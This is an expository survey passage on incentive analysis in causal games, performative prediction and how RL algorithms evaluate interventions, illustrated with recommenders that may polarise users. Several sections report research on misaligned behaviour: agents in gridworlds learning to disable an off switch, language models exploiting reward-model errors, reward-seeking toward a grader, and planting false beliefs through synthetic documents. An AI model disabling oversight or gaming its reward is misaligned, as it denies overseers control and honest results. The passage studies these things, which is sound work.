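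In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of an apparently reasonable diagram that treats only the critic in this system as an agent. In the diagram, the path from Q to W runs through Y and bypasses the state and the reward, so the critic has no instrumental control incentive on either. Kenton and colleagues consider this conclusion wrong because, in any practical sense, the system is trying to influence both. They attribute the mistake to the diagram, since their procedure for identifying agents finds two agents, not one.

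The definition of an instrumental control incentive was written for one agent, and applying it separately to each agent in the two-agent diagram fails. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, the critic predicts both correctly, and the actor takes the better one. If we set the state to what the worse action would have produced, the actor's utility stays at 1, because it depends on the critic's prediction and not on the reward. If we change the critic's predictions in one episode, the actor's policy stays the same, and so does the state. Neither agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the state, although together they reliably bring about the better state. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a useful concept for several agents would have to capture this joint influence.

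They also offer a coarser diagram, A → S → R, in which actor and critic form one agent whose utility is the reward. Setting the state to what the worse action would have produced now lowers utility from 1 to 0, so the diagram shows the expected incentive. The same applies to the recommender. Neither it nor the predictor has an incentive on opinions when we analyse them separately. If we merge them, the reward is on average the real click rate, and the diagram becomes that of design A.

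Merging assumes that the parts together act like one agent that maximises reward, but they may not. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts −1 for the better action and correctly predicts 0 for the worse one. The actor takes the worse action, the critic's error on that action is zero, and neither can improve alone. The coarse diagram would predict that the system takes the better action.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes extending incentive concepts to several agents and decisions as "by no means trivial", and *causal games* were meant to help with this. In the paper's worked example, a human and a robot act in turn for a shared reward that only the human can observe. The example avoids the difficulty by assuming that all actions but the robot's last have already happened, which leaves one decision, so the standard criteria apply. The diagram admits a response incentive on the human's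 preferences, which the human's last action can reveal, and an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But because the earlier actions are taken as given, the analysis does not cover how the human would have behaved towards a robot with a different policy.

Another difficulty is that information can harm an agent when others know the agent has it. Suppose a traveller has an even chance of having to cancel a trip at a cost of 10, which is worth −20 to them because they are cautious. Insurance costs 6, which is worth −8. The traveller buys it, since going without is worth −10 on average, and the insurer earns 1 on average. Now suppose travellers learn in advance whether they will have to cancel. If the insurer knows this, it stops selling, because only people who were going to claim would buy. The traveller then gets −10 on average instead of −8, so the information is worth −2. If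 the insurer doesn't know, the traveller buys only when they will have to cancel and gets −4 on average, so the information is worth 4. A definition for several agents therefore has to specify who knows about the new observation.

### Using the arrows between mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised diagrams might support incentive analysis even when mechanisms other than the agent's policy depend on one another, but they leave this to future work. Their framework presents three obstacles to this.

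One assumption of Kenton and colleagues' procedure, mentioned in section 5, is that agents do not exploit their influence on other mechanisms. Their paper illustrates what this excludes with an abstract two-agent game, which can be made concrete with the example of a school. A teacher chooses what an exam covers and cares only about what students learn. Students care about their marks and choose what to study before they see the exam. Changing one exam the night before has no effect on learning, but if the teacher always examines the hard topics, students will study them. The teacher's policy affects the teacher's utility only through the students' policy, so the procedure would label the exam and the teacher's utility as chance nodes. The paper leaves open how to generalise the procedure to cover such agents.

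A mechanised diagram also leaves out the variable of interest, which in design B is the opinions in the logs. The diagram has arrows to the predictor from the policy and from the mechanism of opinions, but no node for the logged opinions. The arrow from the policy would be there even if posts changed nobody's opinion, as in the cycle-lane example. An analyst cannot add the logs as an ordinary variable that points to the predictor's mechanism, because Kenton and colleagues allow no arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms. The policy diagram avoids this restriction by making the predictor an ordinary variable.

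The loop between policy and predictor has several solutions. The definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on potential responses, which are not well defined until something selects one of these solutions.

Later work on the framework has pursued other aims. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) lists dynamic settings and optimisation among the things causal games do not yet capture easily. Friedl and colleagues use ordinary influence diagrams and call an agent robustly capable if it has an optimal policy for every change in its environment. In one of their examples, a weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and stops relying on it. Their definition specifies how the policy adapts to such a change, but if the engineers also refitted a predictor, the analyst would have to include the refitting in the description of the change.

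### Stating which parts can adapt

A less ambitious repair keeps the old definitions but attaches to each result a list of the parts that may adapt. Mishra and colleagues provide the tools for this. They build every intervention in a causal game from four basic ones:

- replacing the distribution of an ordinary variable, possibly giving it different causes
- replacing a mechanism, or the rule by which an agent selects its policy
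- adding an ordinary variable
- removing an ordinary variable

Adding or deleting an arrow counts as the first kind. A change to an ordinary variable can also alter the arrows between mechanisms, in which case the analyst has to redraw them. In the hiring problem, if everybody must go to university, the firm learns nothing from a degree, and its best policy no longer depends on the workers' policy.

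Mishra and colleagues arrange the basic interventions in stages so that some agents can see a change and others cannot. After each stage, they work out the agents' policies in the current game and fix the policies of agents who will see no later changes. A later stage can also undo an earlier one, so an agent can adapt to a change that never takes effect. An analyst could describe a recommender trained in a faulty simulation this way.

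An action-level intervention then changes one of the recommender's decisions without the predictor being able to see the change, while a policy-level intervention changes the recommender's policy and the predictor can see it. In the leader-follower game from section 2, committing to the worse action gives the leader a payoff of 3 if the follower sees the commitment, but only 1 if the follower doesn't.

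The method can also describe combinations that "before" and "after" leave out. In section 2's example of a change that stops posts from affecting opinions, the predictor adapted only together with the policy. If only the predictor adapts, the "always polarising" recommender keeps showing polarising posts, and the predicted click rate and the reward both fall to 0.3.

We can now define an instrumental control incentive relative to a set of adapting parts. If the set is empty, we get the definition of Everitt and colleagues, under which there is no incentive on opinions in design B. If the set contains the predictor, we get the comparison from section 5, which shows an incentive under "always polarising". Both results are correct, and analysts can avoid confusing them by reporting the set with each result.

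The new definition has no graphical criterion of its own, so the analyst loses much of the convenience of graphs and has to solve the game with actual numbers. Mishra and colleagues note that their algorithm is intractable in general. The analyst must also know what the engineers will refit and when.

### "Every optimal policy" when there are several equilibria

Response and instrumental control incentives require a condition to hold under every optimal policy. With one agent and no fitted parts, all optimal policies give the agent the same expected utility, so it matters little which one the agent adopts. But equilibria can differ greatly in the utility they give each agent. Fox therefore allows a causal question to have a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* suggests asking whether an incentive exists under all equilibria or only some.

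In design B with retraining, an incentive to influence opinions exists under some stable policies but not others (section 5). For safety, it is more cautious to count the incentive as present if it exists under at least one stable policy, though this standard also includes equilibria that training would rarely reach, such as the fragile mixture with two thirds polarising posts.

Averaging over equilibria can hide large differences. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* models a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Before the ban, the lower price elsewhere exactly offsets the trouble of switching for the 72 percent of customers who shop around, so they neither gain nor lose by it. Depending on which of them switch, the share of customers switching is 0, 28.8, 43.2 or 72 percent. After the ban, it is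 0 or 43.2 percent. If all equilibria are equally likely, the ban lowers switching by 14.4 percentage points on average. But depending on the equilibria before and after the ban, the change could range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2.

Mishra and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a change counts as an improvement only if the worst equilibrium after it is at least as good as the best one before. They apply it to the worker's chance of getting a job in the hiring problem. If agents cannot randomise, even doing nothing passes, because the firm hires every worker in every equilibrium. If they can randomise, doing nothing fails, because in another equilibrium the firm hires only four in five workers without a degree. Making every worker hard-working passes in both cases.

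There may also be no optimal policy. In the leader-follower game, if the leader commits to the better action with probability two thirds, the follower is indifferent between two responses. The leader gets 3.67, its best possible payoff, if the follower picks the response the leader prefers, and 1.67 otherwise. If the follower would pick the other response, the leader can get arbitrarily close to 3.67 by choosing a slightly lower probability, but can never reach it. No policy is then optimal, and any condition on "every optimal policy" holds trivially.

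For counterfactual questions, we must also decide which policies carry over from the actual situation to the imagined one. Fox describes a "closest possible world" principle that keeps a policy if the change leaves the agent's set of rational choices the same. The principle keeps or drops policies together if they depend on one another, as those of the recommender and the predictor do if we draw both as agents. If it drops them, the answer covers every equilibrium of the changed system. For a recommender that has always shown calm posts, the answer could then include "always polarising", even if the change is so small that a recommender retrained from its current policy would still show calm posts.

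## Which intervention does a learning algorithm in effect evaluate?

If engineers keep refitting the click predictor in design B, the recommender can end up showing only calm posts or only polarising ones, depending partly on the algorithm that trains it. Ordinary training algorithms contain no causal diagram, but they change a policy by comparing rewards, and every such comparison holds some things fixed. In the notation of section 2, an algorithm might in effect compare J(r; r) with J(q; r), where everything else stays fitted to the current policy r, or with J(q; q), where everything else has adapted to the new policy q.

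### Retraining on the latest data

The simplest case is a predictive model that its owners keep retraining. Here, stable policies correspond to what Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively stable* models, and policy-level optima correspond to *performatively optimal* models. Once a stable model is deployed, no other model has lower loss on the resulting data. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

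When an engineer fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced, the engineer compares models on fixed data, so retraining can only settle on a stable model. For example, the bias of the coin in section 2 shifts towards the forecast. With retraining, a forecaster who starts at 50 percent moves to 70, then 74, then 74.8, and approaches the stable forecast of 75. A forecaster who starts at the optimum of 83 percent also moves towards 75.

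Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Convergence can fail if any of these conditions is missing. For example, if the loss has no curvature, then however weakly the data respond, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 forever even though 0 is stable. The recommender's reward is linear in the share of polarising posts, so it has no curvature either and the theorem does not apply. The recommender has three stable policies instead of one.

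A second theorem shows that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Ignoring the response therefore adds little loss if the data respond weakly and the loss curves strongly. Without such conditions it can add a lot, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

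Perdomo and colleagues also analyse an engineer who takes a single gradient step on the current data before collecting new data. Under a stricter condition, this procedure converges to the same stable model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* extends both results to policies that act over many steps, after adding a regularising term to the reward. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* finds that, in a certain class of games, several agents learning independently by policy gradients also reach an approximately stable equilibrium.

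### Learning the value of actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward follows each action and come to favour the actions with the highest estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies these value-based learners in environments where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful style probably looks better. But if a manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off. The manufacturer needs to know the effect of changing the policy, but the daily experiment measures only the effect of changing one day's driving.

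The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds 5. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put either 10 or nothing in the opaque box. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, the box holds 10 with probability p. The average rewards are then

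- 10p for taking the opaque box alone,
- 10p + 5 for taking both boxes, and
- 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

As an action, taking both boxes is always worth 5 more than taking one. But a policy of always taking both earns 5, while always taking one earns 10.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can only converge to a ratifiable policy, provided that its value estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner ends up with a reward of 5. For a single decision, a ratifiable policy is the same as a stable one.

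The learner also has to keep exploring. If it stops, its estimates for actions it no longer takes can stay wrong, and the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition. A learner could therefore settle on taking one box and earn 10, but only because it never learned that taking both would have earned more.

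Some learners never converge. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the optimal one, is to choose each of the two cities with equal probability. A common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores. It cannot converge here because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. A learner whose action probabilities rise smoothly with its estimates reliably found the right mixture in experiments on a variant of the problem, if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which this learner almost surely never converges.

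A learner could avoid these limits by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider. They suggest learning to predict reward as a function of the policy as a possible way forward, but say it was still unclear whether this would be practical. More recently, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implemented an agent for small problems of this kind. The agent plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward over a set of possible environments, including ones that depend on its policy.

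### When something overrides the chosen action

Langlois and Everitt study the decision processes described in section 6, in which a supervisor or a fault may override the policy's choice of action. They show that standard algorithms differ in how they respond to these overrides, even though they all find the same policies when nothing interferes.

Three of their algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that follows action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the algorithm observes the executed action, the reward R and the next state s′, and moves its estimate towards a target:

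| Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) | The next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimate |
| Virtual Sarsa | R + γ · Q(s′, a′) | Drawn from the policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | R + γ · Q(s′, a′) | The one actually executed |

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. All three algorithms record the executed action, so each learns correctly what follows if an action takes place. They then choose the action with the highest estimate, as if choosing it guaranteed that it would take place.

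Q-learning and virtual Sarsa evaluate an action as if the agent's choices would be executed at every later step, because their targets use the action the agent would choose next, even if something would override it. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be optimal if no action were ever overridden. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed, so its estimates include the effects of overrides from the next step onwards, but not in the current step. Empirical Sarsa may have no solution to converge to.

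Evolution strategies try out many policies, add up the reward each one earns, and shift towards the policies that earned the most. They assume nothing about how actions lead to rewards, so interference in the current step counts as much as interference later on.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small gridworlds adapted from work by Jan Leike and others, training each algorithm 15 times in each gridworld. In the first, the agent walks to a goal past a spot where a supervisor may permanently stop it, unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the second, there is a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's chosen one 90 percent of the time.

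| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The designers want a "no" in both columns, but each algorithm either accounts for later interference in both gridworlds or ignores it in both. Virtual Sarsa was less steady than the others, and some of its runs on the off-switch task switched between the two behaviours. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate. In a third environment, with three states and a supervisor whose reaction depended on the policy as a whole, the algorithms again differed as the theory predicts, and only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward.

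Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (as Sarsa does) or about another one (as Q-learning does). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy yet behaves like Q-learning.

What the agent learns also depends on which action the engineers log. If they log the action the drunken agent chose instead of the one it executed, the random stumbling becomes part of how the world responds to that choice, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference depends on nothing but the state and the policy's action probabilities in that state, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy.

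A further experiment shows how much the two levels can differ. An agent chooses among three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tends to execute actions that the policy gives low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa correctly learned that pulling the first lever pays 1, and chose it every time. The environment pulled that lever only about 2 percent of the time, and their average reward was −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to give the worst lever the highest probability and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, earned −0.54 with a policy unlike the others, and Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour to later work.

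### Selection among learners

A learner that considers only its present reward can still end up acting on later effects if something else selects among learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
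|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. Steady defection therefore pays −1/2 a round and steady cooperation pays 0. If the agent cooperates now with probability q and cooperated in the previous round with probability r, its expected reward is

J(q; r) = r − q/2 − 1/2

Raising q alone lowers the reward, but raising q and r together increases it, because J(q; q) = q/2 − 1/2. Defection is therefore the only stable policy, even though steady cooperation is optimal at the policy level.

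Krueger and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE and gave future rewards no weight. As intended, the agents learned to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and discounting had not changed. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. In these terms, population-based training revealed an incentive that had been hidden under REINFORCE alone.

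One reason is that selection covers a longer period than the learner's own updates. If selection happens every ten rounds, an agent that has been defecting has received the lower rewards caused by most of its earlier defections. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round. In that case, an agent that starts to defect among cooperators earns 1/2 once, then −1/2 in the next round because it is playing against its own defection. It then becomes a candidate for replacement. The current policy and the previous action tend to match, so even the latest reward gives information about the policy's past effects.

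Two further experiments separated these explanations. Krueger and colleagues first replaced the selection step with a second layer of REINFORCE, which maximised the sum of rewards over each interval. Cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. To test the effect of matching actions alone, they then used Q-learning with no selection and no weight on the future. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. In a larger set that included these five, 10 of 30 runs failed in this way.

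The Q-learning agents kept one average reward for each action. Because they tended to repeat their actions, the average for cooperation came largely from rounds that followed cooperation, and the average for defection from rounds that followed defection. This can hide the immediate gain from defecting, and in the runs where agents failed to learn to defect, the two averages stayed close, at about −0.07. These failures depended on an unusual start, with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that always followed cooperation; without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

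These runs are compatible with the theorem of Bell and colleagues, which covers only policies that converge. If an agent's policy converged, each action would be drawn from it independently of the one before. Successive actions matched in the failed runs because the agents kept switching between long spells of cooperation and short spells of defection.

### A simulated recommender and context swapping

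Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. For each of ten types of user, it predicted which of ten types of article they would click on. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. So the recommender could become more accurate by learning about its users or by making them easier to predict.

Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. This comparison partly reflects the better performance of the selected recommenders. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60 percent and smaller shifts when it was below. The simulation assumes that recommendations influence users, so it provides evidence about training methods, not about how much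 real recommenders change people. The pattern also required that the mix of users be roughly even at the start and change faster than individual interests.

To fix this, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. With swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. If everyone else cooperates with probability r, a learner with policy q earns J(q; r) instead of J(q; q), so selection favours defection again.

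Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in small populations with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the shifts when combined with population-based training, and without such training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit that setting, because the copies of the environment diverge and a recommender that works well in one may do badly in another.

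### Reward models that engineers refit

These experiments used very small learners. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, the fitted variable is a reward model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. Engineers fit it to people's judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model tends to exploit the reward model's errors, partly because it produces responses unlike those the reward model was fitted to. A common remedy is to collect judgements on the latest responses, refit the reward model and train the language model again.

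The reward model stays fixed within each round, so training compares possible policies q by J(q; r), where r stands for the policies whose responses the reward model was fitted to. Over several rounds, the procedure resembles the repeated retraining that Perdomo and colleagues analysed.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this procedure on a language model with 410 million parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could check whether responses that scored higher on the refitted reward model were also better by the judge's standard. The gap between the refitted model's scores and the judge's shrank from round to round as the refitted models came closer to the judge. For most methods, gains became small after three rounds, and with every method some exploitation of the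 reward model's errors remained after four.

The methods differed in what each round kept from the earlier ones. Fitting the reward model to the judgements from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. It also makes the reward model depend less on any single policy, because by the fourth round only a quarter of the data come from the latest policy. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also robust, although it limited how far training could go. Versions that continued from an earlier round's policy often failed to recover from errors they had learned to exploit early on.

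The judge in this experiment never changed, so the language model had nothing to gain by influencing it, and refitting only corrected the reward model's errors. If the judges were people whose preferences changed in response to what they read, refitting could also pass those changes on to the reward model, as in design B. Each round of training would still treat the current reward model as fixed. But a developer who ran several complete pipelines and kept the one with the highest score after the final refit would be selecting among policies after the response, much as population-based training does.

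### Policy gradients that include the response

A policy gradient algorithm changes a policy in the direction in which reward rises fastest, so we can ask which slope it follows. For the recommender in design B, the reward is J(q; r) = 0.5(1 − q) + q(0.3 + 0.3r). A small increase in q, the share of polarising posts, changes the reward at a rate of −0.2 + 0.3r if the predictor is held fixed and −0.2 + 0.6r if it adapts.

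| Current share of polarising posts | Slope with the predictor fixed | Slope with the predictor adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1/2 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The two slopes have opposite signs whenever the share of polarising posts is between one third and two thirds. For example, when half of the posts are polarising, an algorithm that follows the first slope moves towards calm posts, and one that follows the second moves towards polarising ones.

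Standard policy gradient methods estimate the first slope because they treat the environment as fixed while the policy changes. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for the second slope and uses it to build what the paper describes as the first policy gradient algorithm designed to account for the environment's response.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* takes a more direct approach by estimating the slope from the rewards of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. The paper proves that this reaches the optimum in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly, every state comes up often enough, and a term that rewards random behaviour outweighs the environment's response. Under these assumptions, any policy that no small change can improve is optimal.

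Such an assumption matters in the recommender example because small moves away from "always calm" lose reward even after refitting (section 2). An algorithm that follows the second slope would therefore also stay there, so including the response in the gradient is not enough to find the policy-level optimum. Finding it requires trying a policy far enough away, letting the predictor adapt and comparing the results. This is slow in practice because each comparison takes as long as users and engineers need to respond.

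In tasks with many steps, the comparison can be narrower still. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two tests of stability, both of which hold the environment fixed as the current policy has made it. The global test lets a rival policy act throughout an episode, so the rival may reach states that the current policy rarely visits. The local test weights each change of action in a state by how often the current policy visits that state. If a single policy passes the local test, no small change to it brings a first-order gain in the environment it has produced.

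The paper studies mixtures, in which the learner draws one of several policies at the start of each episode. A simple learning rule produces a mixture that comes as close as desired to passing the local test, however abruptly the environment responds to the policy. No such guarantee exists for the global test, because in one of the paper's examples every mixture fails it by at least a fixed amount, even though one mixture passes the local test exactly. The paper obtains approximate global stability when the policy can change the transitions between states only by a limited amount. Neither test counts the rival policy's own effect on the environment, so even global stability does not guarantee a policy-level optimum.

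### The diagram an algorithm optimises

Langlois and Everitt draw a separate influence diagram for the problem that each algorithm solves, and note that it may differ from the causal structure that generates the data. For Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, the diagram has an arrow directly from the policy to the agent's actions, but none from the supervisor's rule to those actions. It therefore contains no incentive to avoid the supervisor, even though the agent trains under supervision. The diagram for evolution strategies includes the arrow from the supervisor's rule and allows for the incentive. An analyst who diagrammed only the true off-switch gridworld would correctly find that disabling the switch increases reward, but would wrongly predict that a Q-learning agent learns to disable it.

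Designers can use this difference to keep an agent from learning to resist interruption, but the protection lasts only as long as the training procedure stays the same. Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm can reveal an incentive. An agent that doesn't account for interventions on its actions can also perform worse, as the whisky gridworld shows.

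A single system can also combine algorithms that solve problems described by different diagrams. Suppose a company trains twenty copies of the recommender in design B, each with its own users and its own regularly refitted predictor. Each copy follows the slope with its predictor held fixed. Nineteen settle on "always calm" and earn 0.5, and one settles on "always polarising" and earns 0.6. If the company then keeps the copy with the highest reward, it deploys the polarising one. The original diagram of design B, with no arrow from opinions to reward, describes the problem that each copy's training solves. The company's choice among the copies depends on how their users' opinions have changed, so the diagram for that choice needs the arrow.

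## How can one test which intervention a trained system responds to?

An experimenter can change how a system's actions affect the world, let the system adapt, and check whether its policy changes. Kenton and colleagues turn this test into a procedure for finding the agents in a set of variables. The procedure is meant to separate agents from things that do well by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

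### The discovery procedure

The experimenter needs a list of variables, and a way to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Pick two items, hold all the others fixed, and vary the first. If the second ever changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every ordered pair.
2. Take an arrow between two mechanisms, from W̃ to Ṽ. Make everything directly downstream of W ignore its causes, then vary W̃ again. If Ṽ still responds, W matters for its own sake and is more than a means to something else.
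3. Now make everything directly downstream of V ignore its causes instead, and vary W̃ once more. If Ṽ still responds, it is not adapting for the sake of V's effects.
4. If Ṽ responds in step 2 but not in step 3, label V a decision and W a utility of the same agent. Variables that never get either label are chance nodes.

In design A, the reward is real clicks. If posts stopped polarising people, retraining would change the policy from "always polarising" to "always calm", so an arrow runs from Õ to D̃. If clicks came at random regardless of posts and opinions, the policy would no longer respond to how posts affect opinions, so the user's opinion is a means. The policy also responds to changes in what produces clicks, and nothing lies downstream of clicks, so clicks are the utility.

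Each change must hold in every episode so that the system can adapt to it. The example at the end of section 2, where posts stop affecting opinions in design B, is such a test. The "always polarising" recommender becomes calm only if the engineers also refit the predictor, so it responds to users' opinions only through the predictor.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under these assumptions:

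- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents act optimally in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets.
- Agents always break ties the same way.
- Only policies adapt for the sake of downstream effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and agents can learn of the change.

If a human and a robot assistant share a utility, for example, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. Optimality is also a demanding assumption for trained systems, since a policy may fail to change only because training got stuck. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggests a graded alternative that compares how well the agent performs with and without an intervention. The range of environmental changes the agent handles measures its robustness,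 and the range of new goals it handles measures how easily one can redirect it.

### Whose incentives does the diagram describe?

A frozen policy, like the thermostat in section 1, usually fails this test on its own but can pass when considered together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues think that including this process, though inconvenient, makes sense because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

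An incentive diagram for a trained recommender therefore describes the recommender together with its training. Suppose two platforms use identical frozen recommenders that always show polarising posts. One platform trained its recommender on real clicks, while a programmer at the other wrote the rule by hand and will never revise it. If posts stopped polarising people, only the first platform's next recommender would differ. The diagram of design A is correct for the first platform but not the second, even though users could not tell the two recommenders apart.

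Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices of boundary are unavoidable. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, an observer must choose where it ends, which causal variables to consider, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. A fixed policy counts as adapting if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. This is less of a problem for incentive analysis, because once an analyst has specified which parts may adapt, an experiment can determine whether the policy changes.

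The boundary can also enclose several agents, as in section 6, where the recommender in design B was merged with its predictor. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proposes treating a group as one agent when doing so predicts the group's behaviour. By that standard, the merger is justified if the two settle on "always polarising", but not if they settle on "always calm", which gets fewer real clicks.

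### What counts as a mechanism?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues do not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

Whether a system's policy responds to an intervention can depend on how we model the system. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see where the cheese is. The same problem arises with a thermostat that briefly switches on the unit it controls, notes whether the room gets warmer or colder, and uses the unit accordingly from then on. If we treat the result of this trial as an observation, the thermostat follows one fixed rule, and rewiring the unit changes only what it observes. If we instead treat the wiring as a mechanism and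 the thermostat's behaviour after the trial as its policy, the policy adapts to the wiring, and the thermostat counts as an agent even if we leave its designers out of the analysis.

The alternative that MacDermott and colleagues propose needs no mechanism nodes. It measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain utility. For each attainable level of expected utility, the analyst finds the most random policy that reaches it. Among these policies, the analyst then picks the one that best predicts the system's actual choices. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

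max_π′ E_π[log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n)]

where π is the system's policy and π′ ranges over the most random policies. The second term subtracts what one would get by guessing uniformly. If there are two actions and one of them is right, a system that always chooses the right one scores 0.69. A system that chooses it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A system that always chooses the wrong action also scores 0.69, because it is equally unlikely to do so by accident.

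This measure works on a frozen policy, but it doesn't show what the policy would respond to. In the running example, the "always polarising" recommender scores 0.69 both for pursuing real clicks and for pursuing the clicks predicted by a model fitted to its logs, because both goals favour the same posts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system is observed. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from goals that merely coincide with them.

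### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model with frozen weights can act differently after reading that its situation has changed. We can describe this as a fixed policy responding to a new observation, or as the model choosing a new policy for a new environment. Researchers can also change what a model has learned about its situation by training it further.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses further training to study reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The *grader* is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts just like one that does what the developers want, so, as with real and predicted clicks, one cannot tell them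 apart by observation alone.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separate the two by changing the model's beliefs. They generate thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, that describe a false claim as true, then train the model to predict their text. Samuel Marks and others had used this method in 2025 to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model acted on those beliefs.

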